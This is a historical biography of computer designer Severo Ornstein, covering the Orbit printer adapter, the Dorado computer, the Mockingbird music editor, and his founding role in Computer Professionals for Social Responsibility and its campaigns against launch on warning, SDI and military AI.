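The result was Orbit, a set of four circuit cards that plugged into Alto. Xerox's *Programmer's Guide to Orbit, the ROS Adapter, and the Dover Printer* explains the problem it solved. At 350 dots to the inch, a letter-size page contains about 11.5 million dots, far more than an Alto's memory could hold. Orbit therefore built the page in narrow bands, each 16 lines of dots wide, just ahead of the laser:

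1. Before printing, a program on the Alto lists the characters that begin in each band.
2. For each character, the Alto sends Orbit a position, a height and a width, followed by the character's shape, 16 bits at a time.
3. Orbit shifts each group of bits into place and merges it into the band.
4. If a character extends beyond the band, the Alto records where it stopped and resumes there in the next one.
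5. While Orbit fills one band, it sends the previous one to the laser from a second store. The two stores then change roles.

The printer, called the Dover, printed a page a second, which left less than five thousandths of a second for each band. Special circuits did only the shifting and merging, the steps that had to be fastest. Software and microcode determined what went where and kept track of unfinished characters. Microcode is the lowest level of program and controls a processor's circuits step by step.

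In his memoir, Ornstein describes the hardware as his assignment. Xerox credits the idea for Orbit to Lampson, its design to Ornstein, Jim Leung and Sproull, and the microcode to Sproull. About 35 Dovers existed, Thompson writes in *Development of the First Laser Printer*, and several computer science laboratories outside PARC used them.

### Taking on the Dorado

By the mid-1970s PARC's researchers were putting more and more effort into working around the Alto's small memory and low speed. Thacker and Lampson planned a much more powerful successor, the Dorado. Xerox's Systems Development Department, which was supposed to turn PARC's ideas into products, was going to build it. As Pier (1983) recounts in *A Retrospective on the Dorado*, the department decided after the first design sketches that it needed a smaller, cheaper machine, and shelved the project. That left nobody else to make the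 Dorados that the Computer Science Laboratory still wanted.

In early 1977, Ornstein and the other hardware designers balked at finishing a computer that others had started, because they preferred to invent their own. Taylor called a series of laboratory-wide meetings, which Ornstein compared to a condemned prisoner's discussions with his executioners. Ornstein concluded on a long backpacking trip that he had to build the computer or leave PARC, and one colleague did leave.

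When he was asked to lead the project, Ornstein set conditions. He wanted McCreight as an equal partner because one of them had to know what he was doing. He also wanted a large crew and a schedule of about two years to a working prototype, which everyone else thought absurdly pessimistic. Lampson told him privately that nobody would have the courage to start such projects if they knew how hard the work would be. Ornstein kept his estimate because he thought slipping deadlines would hurt morale more than a long schedule would.

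Pier's chronology largely supports Ornstein's account. A team of about ten formed in June 1977, and by the summer of 1978 its first prototype, Model 0, was running the Alto's software. The team then redesigned nearly every section, and Model 1 was working by the spring of 1979. Pier recalled that the laboratory had hoped to begin production by mid-1978, which fits Ornstein's memory that his colleagues were optimistic. But the redesign added about nine months, and outside suppliers needed more than a year to produce the circuit boards successfully. Manufacturing began in 1980 at about one Dorado a month, and by 1983 about 40 were in service.

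### How the Dorado worked

A Dorado's speed depended on its cycle, the time between one step of its microcode and the next. The designers planned on 40 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). Lampson and Pier (1980), in *A Processor for a High-Performance Personal Computer*, reported 50 nanoseconds for the prototypes, and Pier later gave 60 for the production machines. He blamed the slower cycle on a naive estimate of the delays in wires and between boards, and on the change to a cheaper wiring method. Each microinstruction took three cycles to complete, but the processor started a new one every cycle, so even at 60 nanoseconds it could finish more than 16 million a second.

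Main memory held up to eight megabytes, and a removable disk held 80. Main memory was slow, so a small, fast memory called a cache kept copies of recently used data. Programs commonly found what they needed there more than 99 percent of the time.

The processor also did work that most computers gave to separate controllers for the disk, screen and network. It had 16 priority levels, called tasks. The lowest ran the user's program, and most of the others each served one device. When a device needed attention, its task took over the processor two cycles later, and the processor afterward resumed the program where it had stopped. Switching wasted almost no time, because the program kept running during those two cycles and each task had its own copy of the essential registers, including the one that recorded its place in the microcode. Two microinstructions could send 256 dots to the screen,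 so a full screen of 1,024 by 808 dots took about 6,500, or less than half a millisecond.

Lampson and Pier wrote in 1980 that the Alto was the first machine to try this sharing. Ornstein, however, told O'Neill that PARC's designers had applied for a patent on the idea and withdrew the application after Wesley Clark, then a consultant, asked how it differed from the multiple program counters on the TX-2. In 1983 Pier credited the TX-2, which supports Ornstein on who had the idea first but does not confirm his account of the patent.

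Ornstein's own technical work was on the instruction fetch unit. PARC's programming languages turned a program into a string of bytes, which the Dorado's microcode had to interpret. While the processor carried out one instruction, the fetch unit read the next few bytes from memory. It looked up the first byte of each instruction in a table to find the instruction's length and the microcode that would carry it out, and had the remaining bytes ready when the processor needed them. A simple instruction could then take a single cycle. Pier estimated that the unit doubled the speed of interpretation. It helped less when a program jumped elsewhere, which structured programs commonly did every five instructions or so, because the unit had to discard what it had fetched and start again.

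*The Dorado* (Lampson, Pier and colleagues, 1981) collects three papers. Ornstein co-wrote only the one on this unit, with Lampson and Gene McDaniel. Pier names Will Crowther, who had also moved from BBN, as another of the unit's designers. He identifies Lampson and Thacker as the Dorado's architects, says that Lampson led the team, and describes McCreight and Ornstein as co-managers. Ornstein told O'Neill that he and another man were "nominally in charge". In his memoir, Ornstein calls the design "all but completed" before his team took over. This may give the team too little credit, since they inherited mostly sketches and rebuilt most of their own first version.

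### A personal computer in another room

The designers had meant the Dorado to sit in an office. Its circuits fitted into less than five cubic feet, but with its disk the machine drew about 2.5 kilowatts, and the fans that removed the heat were loud. The team tried to build a quiet cabinet but could not get enough air through it. They instead put the Dorados in racks in rooms that had housed time-sharing computers, and ran cables to a screen, keyboard and mouse in each office.

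Each Dorado still served one person, who did not share its processor or memory, although the new setup resembled the arrangement that Clark had opposed. The offices were quieter than before. The main drawback was for researchers who wanted to attach experimental equipment, because their computers were now far from their desks.

### Mockingbird

Ornstein's father, Leo, was a well-known pianist and composer, and Ornstein had watched him struggle for years to write down his music. By early 1980, when he was mostly done with the Dorado, Ornstein wanted to make a "music typewriter" that would turn playing into a printed score. He asked Leonard Bernstein, Aaron Copland, Samuel Barber and Virgil Thomson whether they composed at the piano. Almost all of them said they were the only composers who did.

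John Maxwell, an MIT student who spent his summers at PARC, had the same ambition. He had learned the piano partly on a cardboard keyboard and had never written down his own pieces. He and Ornstein designed the editor. Maxwell built most of it on a Dorado in the summer of 1980 and named it Mockingbird.

Recording which keys a player struck, and when, was easy, but after studying piano scores Ornstein came to doubt that a program could work out the score from that record. Maxwell and Ornstein (1983) explained why in *Mockingbird*. Piano music usually contains several parallel strands, called voices. A quarter note means that the next note or rest in the same voice comes a beat later, not that the pianist should hold the key down for a beat. A program therefore has to know the voices before it can work out note lengths, and keystrokes do not reveal the voices. Composers also choose among several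 ways of writing the same sounds, so there is often no single correct score. Any automatic transcriber would make mistakes that a musician had to repair, so Maxwell and Ornstein built the repair tools first.

Suppose a pianist plays E, F and G, one to a beat, over a low C meant to last the whole three-beat measure:

1. Mockingbird records C at 0.00 seconds, E at 0.02, F at 0.60 and G at 1.21, and the first notes of the next measure at 1.80. It displays them as note heads spaced according to time.
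2. The musician asks the program to align notes that are almost simultaneous, and it puts C and E together.
3. The musician enters the key and a time signature of 3/4.
4. Mockingbird plays the notes back, and the musician taps the space bar on the first beat of each measure to insert the measure lines.
5. The musician selects E, F and G with the mouse, assigns them to one voice, and assigns C to another.
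6. The program guesses the lengths. Nothing follows C in its voice for three beats, so C becomes a dotted half note, and the others become quarter notes.
7. The musician corrects any mistakes, and the program spaces the symbols so that whole measures fill each line.

Without step 5, the program might have treated F as the note after C and made C a quarter note. Even with the voices assigned, it could not determine whether the composer wanted a long C or a short one followed by two beats of rest. Maxwell and Ornstein wrote that such guesses were about 80 percent accurate, but they did not describe a test. That was good enough for their purpose, because the musician could see the errors in the score, hear them when the synthesizer played it, and fix them with the mouse.

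The same thinking shaped how the program stored music. The first design had separate compartments for musical structures such as measures and voices, but it could not easily hold notes whose place in the music was still undecided. Maxwell and Ornstein replaced it with a single list of events in time order. The list could hold both raw keystrokes and finished notation, and a musician could work on them in any order.

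In another version of the paper, Maxwell and Ornstein say Maxwell did all the programming while Ornstein advised him and built the connection to the synthesizer. The 1983 report credits Mike Overton, a member of the Dorado's technical staff, with building the connection, so Ornstein may only have designed it.

Maxwell and Ornstein first showed the editor publicly at PARC in October 1980, in *Mockingbird Forum Talk*. It handled only piano music and never ran outside PARC. Ornstein told Garcia, for *Rediscovering "Mockingbird"* (2017), that its most serious use was for his father's seventh piano sonata. Leo Ornstein disliked technology, so he mailed handwritten pages to his son, who entered them and mailed back printed copies for correction. Severo Ornstein also said that several people had told him Mockingbird influenced their own notation software. That evidence is secondhand, but Maxwell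 also heard that outsiders requested the demonstration video more often than any other PARC video.

### Retirement by clerical error

In the summer of 1982, Ornstein and Gould were about to leave for a month's climbing in British Columbia when PARC's personnel office telephoned. The office said that a clerical error had left him out of an offer of early retirement, and asked whether he wanted it. They discussed the offer as they drove north, and called a real-estate agent from a roadside phone booth to ask the agent to try to sell their house. When they returned, the office told him that it had made a second mistake and that he had never been eligible. Ornstein told Pake that his mind had already retired, and the two agreed that he would work one more year and then leave on early-retirement terms.

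He was only in his early fifties, but he thought the most inventive period in computing was over. He told O'Neill that the next decade did not look different enough from the last, since "next year's machine will only be ten times faster". He also wanted more time for music, mountains and the campaign against nuclear weapons that had grown out of an email he sent in October 1981. Taylor could not understand it and asked him, "What will you do?"

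Taylor left PARC too. He had quarreled for years with Pake, who moved up to direct research for all of Xerox. The new head of PARC, Bill Spencer, tried to make Taylor behave, and Taylor promptly resigned. Ornstein and several colleagues expected a mass departure and appealed to Xerox's president and its chairman, without success. Researchers began leaving to join Taylor at the Systems Research Center DEC was opening in Palo Alto, and within a year most of the laboratory's senior members had gone.

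Ornstein admired Taylor and had helped him get the job, so his account may be unfair to Spencer. The move is reflected in the index record for Lampson, McDaniel and Ornstein's *An Instruction Fetch Unit for a High-Performance Personal Computer* (1984), which lists both PARC and DEC's new center as its authors' institutions.

Ornstein briefly considered following his friends to DEC, but retired in 1983 as planned. Around the same time, he and Gould went to Washington for a celebration of the LINC. He remembered the event as the machine's 25th anniversary, though only 21 years had passed since the first demonstration.

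## The turn to activism and the founding of CPSR

The campaign that filled Ornstein's first years of retirement began at PARC in 1981, but he had objected to the military's role in computing long before then. He told O'Neill that he had thought the Vietnam War was a horrible mistake "from day one". He had followed events in Vietnam since the French left, and believed the war would end the same way however long Americans fought. Yet ARPA, a Defense Department agency, paid for much of his work in those years.

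When O'Neill asked whether this had troubled him, Ornstein said that it had, but that the network seemed "benign enough". He thought the early ARPA office had chosen its projects well. He disliked that research needed "a military flavor" before taxpayers would support it, and he would have preferred a civilian agency, such as a reorganized National Science Foundation. In 2015 he told Damer and Weber that the money came through the Pentagon because the average member of Congress knew nothing about the possibilities of computers but would pay attention "if you said you could bomb them better".

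This defense fits the ARPANET better than his earlier missile work at Lincoln Laboratory. Ornstein writes in his memoir that during the missile work he put aside his "embryonic" anti-war concerns because the question of detecting incoming missiles was important.

### The rocket that left its first stage behind

In the late 1950s, Frank Heart's group visited the launch center at Cape Canaveral to look for new uses for computers. The center had a large IBM computer that tracked rockets in flight but controlled nothing. It continually calculated where a rocket would land if its engines stopped, and plotted that point on a chart. A heavy line on the chart marked the safety limit. Every rocket carried explosives in its first stage. If the predicted landing point crossed the line, the range safety officer was to press a button to blow up the rocket.

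The staff told the visitors about a launch in which the second and third stages had taken off together, leaving the first stage on the pad. The computer tracked the stages that were flying. When their predicted landing point crossed the line inland, the officer, who was watching the chart, pressed the button. The first stage exploded and destroyed the launch pad. The predicted landing point kept wobbling inland until the upper stages fell harmlessly into the Banana River. The center then installed a bank of television cameras aimed at the pad.

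The computer had plotted the flight correctly, and the officer had followed his instructions. The mistake was to assume that the explosives would always be aboard whatever the computer was tracking. Having a human make the decision did not help, because he relied on the chart.

Ornstein wrote that lessons like this one later drew him into the debates over how large a role computers should have in deciding whether to retaliate against an apparent missile attack. A commander making that decision would also depend on a computer's picture of events, but could not improve the system after a first mistake. Ornstein heard the story secondhand and published it more than forty years later, so it is better evidence of how his thinking developed than of what happened on the pad.

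### An email at PARC

Ornstein had noticed over the years that his colleagues never discussed politics at work. After Ronald Reagan's election in 1980, threatening talk from Washington and Moscow frightened him enough that he began raising the subject. "They're going to kill me," he remembered thinking, and his children and grandchildren too.

In October 1981 Ornstein emailed the PARC community. His memoir describes the email as a response to irresponsible statements by Alexander Haig, whom he calls the Secretary of Defense. Haig was Secretary of State, and Caspar Weinberger was Secretary of Defense. The memoir says the message set out his fears and announced a new discussion group. In 2015 he remembered it as more of a question, asking colleagues whether they were worried too. Some replied that he had no business raising such things at work, and others that the country had to be strong.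 The people who agreed with him began talking together.

Finn and DuPont (2020), in *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism*, a history of CPSR's first decade, also trace the organization to a 1981 PARC mailing list. They used archives and interviews, although one of their sources for the list is a 1994 interview with Ornstein and Laura Gould. Researchers and graduate students from Stanford soon joined the discussion. PARC was a fairly safe place to hold it. Early members told Finn and DuPont that managers there neither supported their activism nor threatened them over it, and computer scientists knew they could avoid the pressure to apply for military grants there.

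Ornstein did not want to found yet another organization because he expected overhead and "waste motion". Two arguments changed his mind. The first was that computing was so closely tied to the arms race that people in the field had something particular to contribute. The second was that the public regarded computer experts as wizards of a sort, like doctors and priests, and might listen to them on a subject where it would ignore a shoe salesman.

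Sources give different dates for the founding because it took place in stages. The discussion began in October 1981. The group chose the name Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility at a meeting in Palo Alto in the summer of 1982, and in early 1983 it registered as a nonprofit, opened an office and started a newsletter. The Public Sphere Project's *CPSR Dissolution and Gary Chapman, Winner of CPSR's Norbert Wiener Award*, the notice announcing the organization's end, dates the launch to 1981 and says its purpose was to question the Strategic Computing Initiative. That cannot have been the original purpose, since the program began two years later.

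The founders modeled CPSR on Physicians for Social Responsibility, which had campaigned against nuclear war since the 1960s. They copied its local chapters and its practice of speaking from professional knowledge. Ornstein later thought the chapters may have been a mistake, because doctors live everywhere, while computer researchers were concentrated around Palo Alto and Boston. But CPSR grew to 21 chapters and 3,100 paying members by 1988–89, so the model worked better than he suggested, at least for a time.

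Members disagreed about how to argue against military computing. Lucy Suchman, a PARC researcher, asked whether they should object because it was wrong or because it would not work. Brian Cantwell Smith, the first president, strongly favored the technical argument, and CPSR became known for it. The argument allowed people with different politics to work together, and members had special authority to make it. However, it would no longer apply if the technical problems were solved.

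John McCarthy, the advocate of time-sharing, used the same name for a purpose quite different from opposing weapons. His *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility* (JMC, 1984) proposed an organization to promote neglected uses of computers, such as databases that would expose bogus medical and legal degrees.

Gould helped build and run CPSR from its early years. She and Ornstein had planned to live in Europe after leaving PARC, but they stayed because they saw nobody else who would keep the organization going. They also tried to stabilize its finances. Finn and DuPont, citing a 1983 piece by Gould, report that early on a major computing conference refused CPSR a booth and some members lost opportunities because the military funded so much of the field's research.

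### Launch on warning

CPSR was especially concerned about launch on warning, the policy of firing nuclear missiles when sensors report an attack, before any enemy warhead has landed. The policy is attractive because an enemy cannot destroy missiles that have already left. But an intercontinental missile takes only about half an hour to arrive, and one fired from a nearby submarine takes much less. In that time, sensors must detect the attack, computers must interpret the signals, officers must check the result, and a president must decide. Ornstein objected that such haste forces people to rely on computer systems too complex to be trusted.

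False alarms had already happened, including one in June 1980, when a faulty circuit caused American warning displays to show missiles that did not exist. Officers recognized the error because the numbers made no sense and the sensors had detected nothing, but a launch-on-warning policy would leave less time for such checks. Borning (1987) asked whether a computer failure in the American or Soviet warning system could start a war by accident, and whether any country could responsibly adopt launch on warning.

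Former officials had similar doubts. According to Science for the People's *‘Launch On Warning’*, Herbert York, who had directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, wrote in 1969 that the policy was technically workable but that he feared the consequences of a false alarm or a small, accidental Soviet attack. Herbert Scoville, a former deputy director of the CIA, thought even improved equipment might malfunction, and said, "I don't think the fate of the world should depend on computers."

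York's position shows that the argument did not depend on computers failing often. If the chance of a false alarm leading to a launch were only 1 percent a year, the chance of at least one such launch in fifty years would be 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40 percent. A supporter could answer that the true figure was far lower, or that the policy deterred attacks more likely than an accident. No experiment could settle the matter, because only a nuclear attack would test the system completely.

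### The Strategic Defense Initiative

In March 1983 Reagan announced a research program on ways to destroy Soviet missiles in flight, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or Star Wars. CPSR called it an armed early-warning system. A false alarm would not necessarily launch nuclear weapons, but the system would have to respond even faster than one that only gave warning.

Its case had three main steps. The software would be too large and complex to write without serious errors. Programmers normally find such errors by using a system under real conditions, which in this case meant a full-scale nuclear attack. And even a program that met its specification might fail, as in the Cape Canaveral problem, but here an enemy would be looking for a form of attack that its designers had not foreseen.

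CPSR's most useful ally was David Parnas, a software engineer at the University of Victoria who resigned from SDI's computing advisory panel in 1985, writing that the program could not achieve its stated goals. He also wrote that he "could see the dollar figures dazzling everyone" at the panel's first meetings. Parnas did not share all of CPSR's objections to computers in nuclear weapons, which made it harder to dismiss him as a pacifist. CPSR circulated his papers, and Ornstein was still recommending them in 1990.

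The rest of the panel, known as the Eastport group, disagreed and reported in December 1985 that the software was feasible if SDI's planners changed their design. The plans it reviewed relied on tight central coordination. The group instead proposed many battle stations that could operate largely on their own, so that engineers could test a few and infer how the whole system would perform. Parnas answered that the stations would still need one another's data to track their targets, so testing them separately would not show how they behaved together.

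The Eastport design was a serious answer to the objection about size, because a small program is easier to write and test. It answered the objection about surprise less well, because if every station ran the same program, an attack that its programmers had not imagined could defeat all the stations at once. A defense that stopped some missiles might complicate a Soviet attack, but Reagan had promised to remove the threat, and that required a system that would work almost perfectly the first time anyone used it.

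Ornstein recalled that the dispute caused rifts between colleagues. He wrote that some computer scientists "climbed on the bandwagon" for the money and the challenging problems. CPSR arranged many public debates and sent a slide show on the risks of computers in war around the country. He liked to think that this helped to limit the program, but admitted that its cost and repeated experimental failures had probably been "far more effective than our meager efforts". Finn and DuPont put the spending at $22 billion over eight years and cite estimates from the time that SDI as a whole would cost $400 billion to $800 billion. Those figures make his judgment plausible. In 2002, as George W. Bush pressed ahead with missile defense, Ornstein expected the effort to continue indefinitely, because it paid its participants well and appealed to legislators who wanted technical solutions.

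### Strategic Computing

In October 1983 Ornstein's former sponsor, now called DARPA, announced another program. *Strategic Computing* set out a plan to develop a new generation of computing and apply it to critical problems in defense. The Strategic Computing Initiative concentrated on artificial intelligence and had three initial applications: a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for pilots, and a system to help manage a naval battle group. It cost about $1 billion over ten years.

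Ornstein, Smith and Suchman criticized the plan in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1984. They argued that artificial intelligence systems, like all computer systems, "may act inappropriately in unanticipated situations". They considered this a fundamental limit on reliability and concluded that nobody should use such systems to make decisions where a mistake could be devastating. Under their argument, a program might still perform well in every situation its designers had thought of. But war regularly produces situations that nobody has thought of, and the damage from one wrong decision could outweigh the benefit of any number of right ones.

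Many computer scientists, including some at PARC, supported the program because they saw a chance to transform computing research for generations. According to Finn and DuPont, DARPA's managers had included the three military applications to satisfy generals and justify the program to Congress. On that view, Strategic Computing resembled the ARPANET, a broadly useful project paid for from a military budget. Ornstein had accepted military funding on those terms in 1968. But he could object that the plan for Strategic Computing specified a military purpose. It called for a battle-management system to advise commanders in combat, whereas the IMP carried messages regardless of their content.

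He returned to these questions in *Computers in Battle: Will They Work?* (1987), which David Bellin edited with Gary Chapman, CPSR's first executive director. Ornstein's opening chapter, "Computers in Battle: A Human Overview", introduced more detailed research by others, including chapters on SDI, high-technology weapons and the history of military computing. Jon Jacky wrote the chapter on Strategic Computing. Alan Borning's chapter on computer reliability and nuclear war had more than 140 references, which he and his colleagues had collected over about five years.

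### His opinion of artificial intelligence

Ornstein doubted that artificial intelligence could deliver what its promoters were offering the military, but he told O'Neill in 1990 that the subject was the only interesting part of computer science and had drawn him into the field. Clark's lecture in Pittsburgh had been about neural nets, networks of simulated nerve cells. Ornstein never worked on artificial intelligence himself because he preferred problems that had some chance of being solved in his lifetime.

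Ornstein thought artificial intelligence researchers had made very little headway on the field's core problems, such as pattern recognition. In his opinion, most of what people called artificial intelligence was just good programming, including most expert systems, which apply rules gathered from human specialists. People had even applied the label to Mockingbird, his music editor. He accused researchers of winning grants with promises they must have known they could not keep, and said ARPA had sometimes let itself be "bamboozled".

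In his 2002 memoir, Ornstein was milder but still doubtful, writing that many things people do naturally are extremely difficult, if not impossible, to program a computer to do. His example dated from about 1958, when he fed a recording of three piano notes into the TX-2 and printed the sound wave. He could not see where the second note began, and after reading about the physics of pianos he decided that identifying notes from their sound was practically hopeless.

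These technical judgments are now out of date. By 2026 computers routinely recognize faces, transcribe continuous speech and hold conversations, and programs can identify the notes in a piano recording with few errors. Most of these abilities come from neural networks trained on many examples, so the approach that first attracted Ornstein solved problems he had considered out of reach. He was closer to right about the inflated promises of the 1980s and about expert systems, whose handwritten rules contributed little to these advances. The argument he made with Smith and Suchman in 1984 also still holds, because a program that is reliable on familiar material can still misjudge a situation unlike anything in its training.

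### After the Cold War

Ornstein was CPSR's chairman for several years. He and Chapman ran the organization and looked for articles for its newsletter. In the mid-1980s they began printing submissions about online civil liberties, mainly to vary the contents. Civil-liberties campaigners came to see CPSR as an ally, and the topic later became one of its main concerns. Chapman, who had served as a medic with the Army Special Forces, also wanted to move government funding of computer research from the Defense Department to civilian agencies, and Ornstein agreed.

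By March 1990 Ornstein had withdrawn to an advisory board. He told O'Neill that the nuclear threat had greatly diminished and that CPSR, with a budget of nearly a third of a million dollars a year, could function without him. But CPSR's secretary had called its 1989 financial crisis the most serious since its founding. In 1990 the new Electronic Frontier Foundation gave it $275,000 for work on civil liberties, which probably saved it from collapse. Membership fell to 2,100 by 1991 and 1,800 by 1995. Ornstein believed that the end of the Cold War had undone CPSR, because the danger no longer seemed immediate and members turned to many different interests.

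In 1991 CPSR gave its Norbert Wiener Award for Social and Professional Responsibility jointly to Ornstein and Gould. The award was named after the mathematician who founded cybernetics and wrote about the social effects of automation. Parnas had received the first one in 1987. CPSR dissolved in 2013 and gave its last Wiener Award to Chapman, who had died in 2010. The Public Sphere Project notice attributed the closure partly to a general decline in membership organizations, and added that CPSR's original worries about artificial intelligence in battle management and launch on warning were "probably still pertinent".
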